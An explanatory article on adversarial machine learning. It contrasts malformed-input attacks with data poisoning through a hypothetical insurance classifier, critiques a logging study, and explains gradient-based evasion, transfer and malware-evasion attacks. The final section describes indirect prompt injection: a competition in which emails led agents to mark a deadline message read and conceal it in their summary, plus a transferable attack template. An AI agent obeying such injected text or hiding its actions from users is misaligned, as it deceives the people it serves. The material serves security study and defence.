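# Malformed-input attacks on learning systems and how they differ from training-time data poisoning

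## Where can outside data enter a learning system?

A learning system is software that takes its behaviour from examples. For a spam filter, a training program derives the rule for identifying junk mail from messages that people have already sorted, so nobody has to write the rule. This is useful when rules are hard to state, but it also gives outsiders unusual influence over the software, because whoever supplies the examples helps determine the rule. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit this dependence on data, and of defences against them.

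In *Log-related Coding Patterns to Conduct Postmortems of Attacks in Supervised Learning-based Projects*, Bhuiyan and Rahman (2023) use "malformed input" for attacks that feed a system crafted material from outside (an input, training data or a whole model) and reliably get an unintended output. Data poisoning, a better-known term, means inserting or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The terms overlap because both cover training data, and sorting them out takes some knowledge of the parts of a learning system and who supplies each one.

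### From old claims to a decision

Bhuiyan and Rahman open their study with a hypothetical case in which Tracy, a data scientist at a US medical insurer, builds software that reads a patient's medical history and decides whether the insurer pays the claim. The software is a classifier, a model that outputs one of a fixed set of labels, here "approve" and "refuse". They don't specify how the classifier works, so suppose Tracy picks about the simplest one that could do the job.

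She starts by collecting the insurer's old claims, each labelled genuine or fraudulent because the insurer already knows which it is. These form the dataset D of n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. Learning from labelled pairs is called supervised learning.

A model computes with numbers, so a preprocessing step must first turn each claim into numbers. A real system would produce many per claim, but Tracy's produces one, a score s(x) that is higher the more the claim looks like fraud. Among the old claims, the genuine ones have a mean score of 2 and the fraudulent ones a mean of 8.

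Next comes training. The model contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. A loss function ℓ measures how badly a given θ fits one example, and training looks for the θ that makes the average loss over the whole dataset as small as possible:

θ* = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

In the claims system, θ holds two numbers, a centre for the genuine claims and a centre for the fraudulent ones. The loss for a claim is the squared distance between its score and the centre of its class. The mean of a group of scores minimises the average squared distance to them, so training sets each centre to the mean of its class and returns θ = (2, 8). A neural network can have billions of parameters and no such formula for the minimum, so its training program has to lower the loss through many small corrections. In both cases, changing the examples in D can move the minimum.

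Before deploying the classifier, Tracy tests it on a dataset the company provides, and she and her managers like the result. The test estimates how often the classifier is right about claims that resemble those in the dataset, but not how often it is right about claims written to fool it.

The training program then saves θ to a file. During long runs it also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's internal state from which training can resume. These files go to a server, another team, or a public website where strangers download them.

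The last step is inference, the use of the trained model on new inputs. The deployed software loads θ, takes a new claim x, applies the same preprocessing and computes the output f(x; θ). Tracy's classifier approves a claim if its score lies closer to the genuine centre than to the fraudulent one, in other words below the midpoint (2 + 8)/2 = 5:

f(x; θ) = approve if s(x) < 5, and refuse otherwise

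A claim that scores 4 gets its money and a claim that scores 6 does not. Neither of them changes θ. (Some systems do add new inputs to D later and train again, and then the same record plays both parts, first as an input and afterwards as training data.)

Published guidance divides this sequence into different numbers of stages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a training stage from a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions on new data. *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, uses six stages, from planning and design to operation and monitoring. Two stages are enough to say when an attack happened but not how the attacker got in, because the system takes in several things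 at each stage, and they can come from different people.

### What strangers supply

The input x is, by design, the part of the system most open to outside data. An insurer that accepts claims accepts data from anyone who files one. The claimant controls the claim but not the score, so anyone trying to exploit the classifier has to find a medical history that still scores low after preprocessing. Bhuiyan and Rahman describe the same constraint for road signs. Someone who alters a sign cannot set the values that the model in a passing car receives, so the alteration has to survive the steps between the sign and the model.

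Input can come from people other than the user. Many systems built around a large language model search a collection of documents, called a retrieval store, and add what they find to the user's question. Whoever wrote a retrieved document has supplied part of the input, perhaps without ever having access to the system.

The dataset D is harder to reach in a well-run insurance company, but it can still be reached. Tracy's import function reads a table from whatever file path it receives, so anybody who can write to that file can write to D. Outside data can also enter through labels. For example, a shared spam filter that learns from its users' reports accepts labels from anyone with a mailbox, including spammers.

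Data collected from the web can come from an enormous number of suppliers. Some large image datasets link to files on other people's websites, and if one of those domains lapses, its next buyer controls what later downloaders receive from it. The NSA guidance estimates that in many cases about $1,000 buys enough control over such a dataset to poison it effectively, and it puts the figure at $60 for COYO-700M. Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because it publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. A bad edit made shortly before a snapshot can enter the permanent copy before a volunteer reverts it. According to the analysis that the guidance cites, an attacker could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The low prices are a reason to take the attack seriously, but none of these figures is evidence that anyone has carried it out on that scale.

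An outsider can also supply θ itself. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from someone else's pre-trained model and either use it as it is or train it further on their own data. The parameters they download were trained on a dataset they may never see. If the provider trained on bad data, the damage can carry over into every model that others build on top. In other systems, such as federated learning, many outsiders each contribute a little to θ. Participants train on their own machines and send updates to a central server, which combines them.

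Outside data can also enter through files and code. Parameters arrive in a file, and with some formats, loading the file can run code hidden inside it. The training program uses third-party libraries, many of them open source, and Vassilev and colleagues list control over this source code among an attacker's capabilities. Preprocessing code matters just as much. Someone who changes the function that computes s(x) can make the classifier decide wrongly without altering the claims, the dataset or the parameters, so an investigator who checks only those three would find nothing.

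### What an attacker wants and knows

Security engineers classify attacks by the property the attacker breaks, usually integrity, availability or confidentiality. An attack on integrity makes the system produce outputs that suit the attacker, such as approval of a fraudulent claim.

Availability means that other people can get timely and reliable service. An attacker might send inputs that take an unusual amount of computation, or might corrupt the training data so thoroughly that the classifier rejects honest patients and the insurer has to switch it off. Confidentiality covers what should stay secret, such as the parameters or the medical records in D. Work on machine learning often classifies attacks on confidentiality under "privacy", as Vassilev and colleagues do. Malformed-input attacks, which reliably produce unintended outputs, mostly violate integrity, although stolen information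 can help an attacker prepare one.

How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data and the design of the model. In the claims example, this attacker knows how the insurer computes the score and that the cut-off is 5, so they can work out what a claim has to look like without submitting one. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the system works and may only be able to send inputs and see the outputs. That can be enough, because someone who files one claim after another, changing a detail each time, will learn something about where approval begins. Grey-box attackers fall between the two and might know the design of the model but not its parameters.

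Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the access that ordinary users have, and treat white-box attacks mainly as a way to test a system against the worst case. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals but can't necessarily change them. An employee may be able to read θ without having permission to overwrite it, and a stranger who plants a file in D may not know what model the insurer will train on it.

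### Three months later

Within three months of the launch, Tracy's company notices that the software is approving claims for patients the company does not insure. Her managers suspect that someone, maliciously or not, has been writing claims to fool the classifier, and they ask her to find out. She cannot, because the code that imports the data logs nothing.

NIST defines a log as a record of the events in an organisation's systems and networks. In software of this kind, the record comes from statements that developers put into the code to write down details such as the time, the file name and the result. If nobody wrote a statement for an event, the log has no entry for it.

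The managers want a postmortem from Tracy. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter on how the company learns from its own service failures, describes a postmortem as a written record of an incident that covers its impact, its root causes, what people did to resolve it, and the follow-up that should prevent a repeat. Bhuiyan and Rahman use the word more for the investigation than for the document. Their sense is the one that matters for Tracy, because she has to find the root cause before she can write it down.

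Tracy also lacks provenance, the history of a thing. NIST's *provenance* entry covers the origin, development, ownership, location and changes of a system or component and its data. A log entry could show that the training program read a table of claims on a certain morning, while the table's provenance would show which office or vendor it came from and who had edited it since.

The managers' theory concerns claims that people submitted to the finished classifier, but the missing log statement belongs in a function that imports data for preprocessing and for building the model. Bhuiyan and Rahman later connect the same line of code with data poisoning. The example does not make clear whether that function also reads the claims that patients send in after launch. If it does not, a complete log there would have recorded the training file but none of the suspicious claims, so the managers' theory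 would remain unconfirmed.

Accuracy can also fall without an attack, because the data that reach a deployed model tend to change over time, a process known as data drift. The NSA guidance offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning: gradual changes suggest drift, and abrupt, large ones suggest an attacker. This is a sensible first check, but it can fail in both directions. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is an upstream system that switches a quantity from miles to kilometres, which is an abrupt change with no malicious intent. And an attacker who slips through a few claims a week would cause no sudden change in the statistics.

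Tracy's classifier approves a claim when its score is below the cut-off, so a wrong approval can come from a wrong score or a wrong cut-off. Somebody may have altered the claim to lower its score, or tampered with the training data so that training put the cut-off in the wrong place. If Tracy had loaded a model from elsewhere instead of training her own, the cut-off could have been wrong from the first day. In each case the insurer sees a payment to a person it does not insure, and it can't tell from the payment which of the three happened.

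## What is a malformed-input attack, and where does the term come from?

A false claim, a doctored set of old claims and a bad model from outside can each cause Tracy's insurer to make the same wrong payment. Bhuiyan and Rahman call all three malformed-input attacks. They define the term twice, but only one of the definitions covers every case.

The narrow definition is in a table that pairs pieces of program code with the attacks they allow. There, a malicious user "concocts an input to the supervised learning system" that reliably produces an output other than the intended one. Most readers would take this to mean that the user submits a false claim to Tracy's finished classifier.

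The wide definition comes a few pages later, in the explanation of why downloads are treated separately from training data. The wording is nearly the same, but the input can now be input data, training data or a model from an external source. Under this definition, someone who slips fifty false claims into the training set has concocted an input, and so has someone who publishes a rigged model and waits for Tracy to download it.

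Tracy's classifier outputs f(x; θ), where x is the claim and θ is the set of parameters learned in training. The narrow definition covers attacks in which the attacker chooses x. The wide definition also covers attacks in which the attacker chooses the training dataset D or θ itself.

Both definitions require the attacker to be able to cause a mistake reliably. Every classifier makes mistakes, and a claimant who profits from one by luck has not attacked it. Bhuiyan and Rahman set no threshold for reliability, so it is unclear whether a trick that works one time in three would count.

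### Where the wording comes from

Bhuiyan and Rahman cite *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* for both versions of the definition. That 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy is about altered inputs that trained models misclassify, so it fits the narrow definition. It is an odd source to cite for attacks through training data or a downloaded model, and the sentence has a much closer match elsewhere.

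The match comes from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), which studies how to build secure learning systems. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) describes a class of attack called input manipulation, in which an attacker "concocts an input to an operating ML system" that reliably produces a different output than intended. In an earlier version of the sentence, from the magazine column *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019), the attacker "creates" the input, and the output differs from what the system's creators intend. The 2020 wording is closer to Bhuiyan and Rahman's.

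A second match in the same table makes it less likely that the unusual verb is a coincidence. Bhuiyan and Rahman define model poisoning as polluting a model with hidden behaviour that third parties "unwittingly" adopt and the attacker later exploits. Seventeen consecutive words of that definition also appear in the 2020 BIML report, in its description of attacks through published models. Bhuiyan and Rahman credit the definition to a 2018 survey by Papernot and colleagues and do not include BIML in their reference list.

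This is strong circumstantial evidence that the wording came from BIML, directly or through another text. Both groups could have copied an older source, but the changes between 2019 and 2020 look more like people revising their own sentence. McGraw and colleagues also cite Goodfellow in their entry on input manipulation, which would explain why the later study cites Goodfellow beside the definition.

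The most important change was the loss of the word "operating" from BIML's sentence, which is about a system that has finished training and is in use. McGraw and colleagues need that word because they treat manipulation of training data and manipulation of models as separate classes of attack. Bhuiyan and Rahman write "supervised learning system" instead, so a reader can take "input" to mean anything that enters the system at any time, which leads easily to the wide definition.

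The list of routes in the wide definition probably comes from a different source, *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations* (2017). In that paper, Xiao, Li and colleagues looked for bugs in three popular software packages for building neural networks. They also described where an attacker could reach an application built on such a package, under the headings malformed input image, malformed training data and malformed models. Bhuiyan and Rahman list the same three things in the same order, but they cite the paper only for the claim that downloading models from remote sources can help attacks through malformed input.

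If that is where the list comes from, the wide definition is harder to defend. Xiao and colleagues describe malformed training data as samples from external sources that someone has polluted or mislabelled, which they say people often call data poisoning. They treated a malformed dataset as a poisoned one, whereas Bhuiyan and Rahman kept the list but treated malformed input and data poisoning as different attacks.

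### Malformed files and well-formed attacks

Most programmers use "malformed" in a simpler sense, for data that break the format a program expects, such as a table row with too few columns or an image file that gives a false size for its contents. A January 2026 security notice in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, uses the word this way to describe a library whose error messages could leak private values into logs when a user supplied malformed data. The notice is a withdrawn duplicate of another one, but its usage is typical. A clearer name for such data is ill-formed input.

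Most of the work by Xiao and colleagues also concerns malformed input. They found dozens of flaws, fifteen of which were listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In one demonstration, they gave an image-recognition program a bitmap file with a false value in its header, which let them run commands on the computer remotely. The flaw was in the code that read the file rather than the neural network, so another program that used the same code to read it would also have been at risk.

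An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that an unchanged model gets it wrong. It is usually well-formed. A photograph of a stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a valid image file, and an altered piece of malware must still run to be of use to the attacker. Tracy's fraudulent claimants likewise have an incentive to fill in every field correctly, because a claim that the import code rejects never reaches the classifier.

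The name can therefore mislead the people who most need to understand it. An engineer told to log malformed inputs will probably log the records that the software rejected, but most adversarial examples would be among the records it accepted. The name is also little help in a literature search. NIST's keywords for the taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and their colleagues (2025) include "evasion" and "data poisoning" but not "malformed input".

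The two meanings sometimes overlap. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the neural-network packages and ordinary image viewers sometimes read the same file differently, so someone checking the training images by eye might approve a picture that differs slightly from the one the model learns from. They also found memory bugs that could let a crafted file overwrite the classifier's answer. Such a file would be ill-formed and would also meet Bhuiyan and Rahman's definition, since someone made it deliberately and the output is wrong, even though the model didn't cause the error.

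### How the study reached its six categories

Bhuiyan and Rahman wanted to tell programmers which lines of code to log, not to build a general theory of attacks. Logging everything slows software down and makes the useful entries hard to find. They therefore looked for "log-related coding patterns", which are recurring pieces of code that an attacker could exploit and that developers should log for that reason.

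In August 2020 they downloaded 103 projects from ModelZoo, a website that collects machine-learning code. They kept only the Python files, 3,004 in total with about 571,000 lines of code, so the data would not show downloads that a project's users make by hand or with a script in another language.

They analysed the files in four steps. First, they wrote each action in the code as a verb and an object, a method from earlier research by King and colleagues on logging in healthcare software. The call `load_images(params)`, for instance, gives the verb "load" and the object "params". Then they checked that the verb matched a basic data operation, such as creating or reading ("load" is a kind of reading).

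Next they consulted four published surveys of attacks on machine learning to see whether an attacker could exploit that operation. The surveys link reading training data to data poisoning, so `load_images()` received that label. Finally they grouped calls with similar jobs, so a call that loads images and a call that loads audio both went into a category for training data.

The attack labels are therefore judgements about what could go wrong at a line of code. Nobody attacked any of the projects or tested whether the recommended logs would help an investigator.

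The result was 54 patterns in six categories:

| Log category | Patterns | Example | Attack it maps to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download forensics | 7 | `wget.download()` | Malformed input |
| Flip label forensics | 9 | `hfw.create_dataset()` | Label perturbation: changing the labels of some training examples |
| Pipeline forensics | 3 | `ArgumentParser()` | Physical domain: altering an object so that the change survives preprocessing |
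| Prediction forensics | 2 | `get_tensor()` | Model stealing: copying a model by querying it |
| Pre-trained model forensics | 10 | `load_checkpoint()` | Model poisoning |
| Training data forensics | 23 | `read_csv()` | Data poisoning |

It is unclear whether there are seven or eight download patterns. Bhuiyan and Rahman give seven in their text, and the total of 54 is correct only if there are seven, but their table lists eight calls.

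Download forensics is the only category that maps to malformed input, and it nearly didn't make the list. Bhuiyan and Rahman each went through the whole procedure separately. One of them ended up with six categories and the other with seven, and download forensics was in the list of six but missing from the list of seven. (The longer list must have contained categories that the shorter one lacked, but they do not name them.)

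They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed on everything. Bhuiyan and Rahman started at 0.6, which by the usual convention is moderate agreement. They talked it over, revised their lists and reached 1.0.

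The initial kappa of 0.6 is more informative than the 1.0 reached after discussion. The 1.0 shows that two colleagues settled their differences, but it is little evidence that a third person would find the same categories. The initial disagreement matters here because one of the two raters, both of whom had a background in software security, saw no need for a download category after working through the same files with the same surveys. The paper doesn't explain what changed that rater's mind.

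### What LOPSUL found

To find the patterns in other projects, Bhuiyan and Rahman wrote LOPSUL, short for "Log Assistant to conduct Postmortems for Supervised Learning". It is a static analysis tool, so it examines code without running it. LOPSUL turns each Python file into a tree of its functions, arguments and assignments and searches the tree for the names on the list. It does not recognise synonyms, so it could miss a download function called `fetch_claims()`. It also does not follow data through a program, so it can detect that some code reads a file, but not that the file came from a stranger's website.

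Precision and recall measure how well such a tool works. Precision is the share of its findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the real instances that it finds. For the first test, a graduate student who was not an author spent 48 hours labelling 156 files by hand. For a second round, Bhuiyan labelled 500 files from GitHub and 500 from GitLab, two large code-hosting sites.

| Test set | Files | Instances | Download instances | Average precision | Average recall |
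|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelZoo | 156 | 86 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| GitHub | 500 | 69 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| GitLab | 500 | 107 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The ModelZoo files came from the same projects that supplied the list of names, so a recall of 0.98 there is not very surprising. The lower figures for GitHub and GitLab better indicate how the tool performs on unfamiliar code.

The study's table of results is a more reliable source for these numbers than the accompanying text, which mixes them up. The text gives 0.95 and 0.91 as the precision and recall for GitHub, and 0.73 and 0.81 as those for GitLab. The scores for the individual categories are consistent with these numbers only if 0.95 and 0.91 are both precision. Bhuiyan and Rahman also say that precision stayed above 0.90 on the new files, which would be false if GitLab's were 0.73.

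The averages need some care as well, because they give every category the same weight however few instances it has. GitLab had 72 instances of training-data patterns and one download. LOPSUL missed the download, so the average recall was

(0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.88 + 0.97) / 6 ≈ 0.81

If the tool had found that one call, the average would have been about 0.98. When the categories are weighted by their number of instances, recall is about 0.96 for GitLab and 0.90 for GitHub, so the tool's overall recall is higher than the published averages.

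LOPSUL found none of the real instances in the GitLab download category, yet its precision there is given as 1. Its precision should be zero if it reported anything and undefined if it reported nothing, because the calculation is then zero divided by zero. The 1 must therefore be a convention. GitHub's label category has the same combination of scores. Without these two entries, the average precision falls slightly, to about 0.94 for GitHub and 0.89 for GitLab.

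None of this helps much with malformed-input attacks. Only three of the 262 instances in the three test sets, which contain 1,156 files, are downloads, and LOPSUL found two of them. Three instances are far too few to measure how well the tool finds downloads, and a longer list of download names might change the result completely.

The main run covered 278 projects: 109 from GitHub, 66 from GitLab and the 103 from ModelZoo. LOPSUL reported 12,283 pattern instances in 34,302 Python files, and training-data patterns were the most common. At least one pattern appeared in 13.52% of the GitHub files, 21.35% of the GitLab files and 36.79% of the ModelZoo files. The study's abstract gives 22% for all files combined, but weighting the three percentages by number of files gives just under 18%.

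The 12,283 figure counts calls whose names match the list, not attacks or missing log entries, and developers may already log some of those calls. The projects were also selected. On GitHub, Bhuiyan and Rahman started with 3.4 million repositories and kept only those that were mostly in Python, had at least five commits a month and ten contributors, and used supervised learning. They acknowledge that private company software, which is what Tracy was writing, might contain other categories.

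### Does the category hold together?

Suppose Tracy gets her old claims from a data vendor. Her program downloads the table with `wget.download()` and opens it with `read_csv()`. Someone at the vendor has changed a few hundred labels so that her classifier will learn to approve a certain kind of fraud.

When a program downloads a poisoned dataset from the internet and then reads it, Bhuiyan and Rahman's scheme maps the download call to malformed input and the reading call to data poisoning, even though there is only one file and one attack. The dataset fits both categories because download forensics is based on where material came from, while training data forensics is based on what the system does with it. Similarly, the scheme maps `misc.download_model()` to malformed input and `load_model()` to model poisoning, although the second call may well open the file that the first one fetched.

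Bhuiyan and Rahman's scheme allows a pattern to belong to several categories, and they list `read_h5file()` under both labels and training data. They could also have put the download calls under data poisoning, but they didn't. They say they kept the two apart because download forensics maps to malformed-input attacks. This reason only holds if malformed-input attacks already differ from data poisoning in some other way.

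The two attacks may differ in what the attacker wants, but Bhuiyan and Rahman's own examples don't fit that distinction. Their table describes data poisoning as an attempt to reduce a system's accuracy, whereas a malformed input reliably produces a wrong output. These goals are different, since an attacker who wants one kind of fraudulent claim approved may hardly affect the classifier's accuracy on everything else. Yet under data poisoning they describe an attacker who adds training data so that a medical model misclassifies a hypothyroid patient, which is a specific error rather than a general loss of accuracy.

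Timing doesn't separate them either, because the wide definition of malformed input includes attacks during both training and testing. In the study's threat model, attacks during training corrupt the model, while attacks at testing time leave it unchanged.

The narrow definition is the easiest to keep separate from data poisoning, but it fits the calls in its own category poorly. A crafted insurance claim arrives through whatever form or service the insurer provides, while most of the download calls fetch datasets or models. (`prepare_url_image()` may be an exception, since a program could use it to fetch a picture to classify.) Altered road signs, a standard example of evasion, are in the pipeline category, where the calls to log are those that load settings. A developer could log every call on the list and still have no record of the claim that fooled the classifier.

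Bhuiyan and Rahman make a similar mistake when they present an evasion attack as poisoning. To illustrate the poisoning of audio data, they describe an experiment in which Carlini and Wagner added a nearly inaudible change δ to a recording x, so that a speech-recognition system transcribed x + δ as whatever phrase they chose. This is evasion because it changes the input to an already trained system and leaves the training data unchanged.

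Logging downloads separately is still useful in practice, because the web address is available at the moment of the download, and code that runs later may have only a local file with an ordinary name. An investigator would want that address whether the file held training data, a model or a single image. This justifies a separate kind of log entry, but it doesn't require defining a separate kind of attack.

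The distinction matters because Bhuiyan and Rahman advise developers to name the attack in each log entry. Tracy's log would then contain two entries for the vendor's table, one naming malformed input and the other data poisoning, even if the vendor had sent her an honest file.

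## How does a crafted input make a trained system fail?

Suppose the vendor supplied an honest table and Tracy's training run went as it should. An attacker can still get a false claim paid by carefully choosing what to put in it, without changing the parameters from (2, 8) or the cut-off from 5. In evasion, the software works as its programmers intended, but the classifier gives the wrong answer because the rule it learned is imperfect. In the other kind of attack, the input triggers a bug in the ordinary code around the classifier, such as the code that opens files. Retraining the classifier won't fix that bug, nor will patching the code improve the learned rule.

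### Finding a change that works

Let y be the correct label for an input x. In evasion, the attacker looks for a change δ that satisfies

f(x + δ; θ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the input, and ε is the largest change the attacker allows. The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same. Without it, the attacker could succeed trivially by turning a fraudulent claim into a genuine one, which the classifier would be right to approve.

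Tracy's classifier gives a false insurance claim a score of 5.3 and rejects it. The claimant then replaces a rare diagnosis with a common one and splits a large bill in two. These changes lower the score to 4.9, which is low enough for the insurer to pay, even though the claim is still false.

An attacker who knows θ can calculate such edits instead of guessing. Training relies on a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The attacker holds θ fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead, g = ∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y), which has one entry gᵢ for each number in x. For a small change,

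ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ≈ ℓ(θ; x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the loss, and therefore the sum, to be as large as possible. (The loss for Tracy's false claim is (s − 8)², and raising it means moving the score away from 8 and towards the cut-off.) Each δᵢ appears in only one term, so the attacker can choose them separately: +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Written together, the choices are

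δ = ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(θ; x, y))

This is the fast gradient sign method, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which Bhuiyan and Rahman cite for their definition. It is called fast because it needs only one gradient computation. A slower attack takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each.

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and chooses a label based on whether the score is positive. Suppose an input has 100 numbers, every weight has size 0.5, and the score is +2.0. The attacker moves each number by 0.05 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each move lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so all 100 together lower it by 2.5, from +2.0 to −0.5, and the label flips.

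In general the shift is εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers the input contains. A small colour photograph can contain 150,000 numbers, so an attacker needs to change each one only slightly. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. In the example with 100 numbers, they would typically move the score by about 0.25, a tenth of the attacker's shift. A classifier can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still fail on a change of the same size chosen by an attacker.

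Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A neural network for all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of 0.25 is visible, but people can still read the digits. For one photograph given to GoogLeNet, a larger image classifier, a change of 0.007 was enough to cause an error. That is about the smallest step a standard image file can record.

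There is less agreement about why this works on neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks fail because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Many networks divide the possible inputs into regions and apply a different linear rule in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the argument's assumption that an image and its altered copy lie in the same region. They lay in different ones, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The attack can work even if the linear explanation is wrong, because a gradient also gives a useful direction on a curved surface.

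### When the attacker can't set the numbers

The calculation assumes that the attacker can change every number in the input freely, which isn't true of malware that still has to run.

Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, measured how much this restriction helps the defender. They used existing tools to alter malicious Windows programs and tested the altered programs on two learned malware detectors. One tool puts random bytes into unused parts of the file and applies the gradient sign method only to those bytes. Between 36% and 93% of the altered programs escaped detection, depending on the tool and the detector. These figures exclude files that the tools had not changed, most of which the detector had already misclassified, so most of the escapes were due to the alterations.

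They also reversed the attack, altering harmless programs so that the detectors flagged between 16% and 98% of them as malware. An attacker could use the same idea to have honest claims refused. But real products may be harder to evade than research detectors. In earlier work that Kozák and Jureček summarise, one tool evaded a research detector 97.7% of the time but commercial antivirus software 48.3%.

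Changes to physical objects have to survive different distances, lighting and cameras. Kurakin and colleagues showed that they can: altered pictures still caused errors after a camera had photographed them. An attacker can prepare for this by looking for one δ that works on average across many versions of the picture:

maximise the average over T of ℓ(θ; T(x + δ), y)

Each T is a transformation, such as brighter light or a different angle. The resulting change usually works less well on any single version than a change made for that version alone, but a driver passes a road sign only once, and the attacker doesn't know what the light will be.

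### Attacking a model without seeing it

The gradient depends on the model's parameters θ, which most outsiders don't have. They can instead compute a gradient on a different model, called a surrogate, and use it to craft an input for the target. This input often makes the target fail too, which researchers call transfer.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a neural network to make altered digits, then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The proposed reason is that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights will partly line up with another's.

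Transfer attacks matter for defence because they leave little to detect. According to OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit software-security group, a typical evasion attack takes thousands of queries when the attacker knows nothing about the model, and roughly a tenth as many when the attacker knows everything about it. A transfer attack needs no practice queries to the target, so the first suspicious input that Tracy's insurer receives could be the one that works.

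Recent commercial models are still vulnerable to altered pictures developed on other models. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attacked models that take both pictures and text and whose parameters are secret. As surrogates they used openly available image encoders, the parts of such models that turn a picture into numbers. They altered a source picture until the encoders' output resembled the output for an unrelated target picture, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255. Then they asked the commercial model to describe the altered picture. They counted an attack as successful if another language model, GPT-4o, judged that description similar enough to the commercial model's description of the target picture.

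In August 2026 they tested five newer models, with an average success rate of 66.7%. They used the same 1,000 pairs of pictures as for an earlier group of models, which allows a rough comparison:

| Company | Earlier model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
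| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

Two of the three companies' newer models did somewhat better, but none came close to resisting the attack. The researchers were testing their own method, and a wrong caption is less serious than a wrong payment. In the same study, an older attack called AnyAttack succeeded only 0.6% of the time on the six earlier models, compared with 75.0% for the new attack. Anyone who tested those models with AnyAttack alone would have wrongly concluded that they were robust.

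### Instructions hidden in text

For language models, the best-known attack at inference is prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions into the model's input to make it do something its user or operator doesn't want. In the indirect form, the instructions are in material the system fetches, such as an email or a web page. For example, a user might ask for a summary of today's messages, one of which contains an instruction to do something else. The attack doesn't change the model's parameters, even if the material stays in a retrieval store and affects other users later.

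Unlike the attacks on images, prompt injection doesn't require the attacker to keep δ small, because an email can contain any text. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to keep the email from acting as a command.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured agents' vulnerability through a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Agents are language models that can take actions such as sending messages or running code. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an agent mark a message about an important deadline as read. The agent's final answer also had to hide this by giving the user an ordinary summary of the inbox.

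The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the number of successes in the competition rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

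The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they could see the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, effort was uneven, and a few skilled people accounted for a large share of the successes. Some co-authors work for companies whose models were tested.

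Prompt injections also transfer between models. Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against one model and reran them on others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on other models, but none from Qwen3 VL, a more vulnerable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, which presented the task as a simulation with a control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

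The reruns are also relevant to Bhuiyan and Rahman's requirement that a malformed input work "reliably". Most attempts failed, but attacks that had already succeeded on the Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model at least half the time, so an attack that is hard to find can still be fairly dependable once found.

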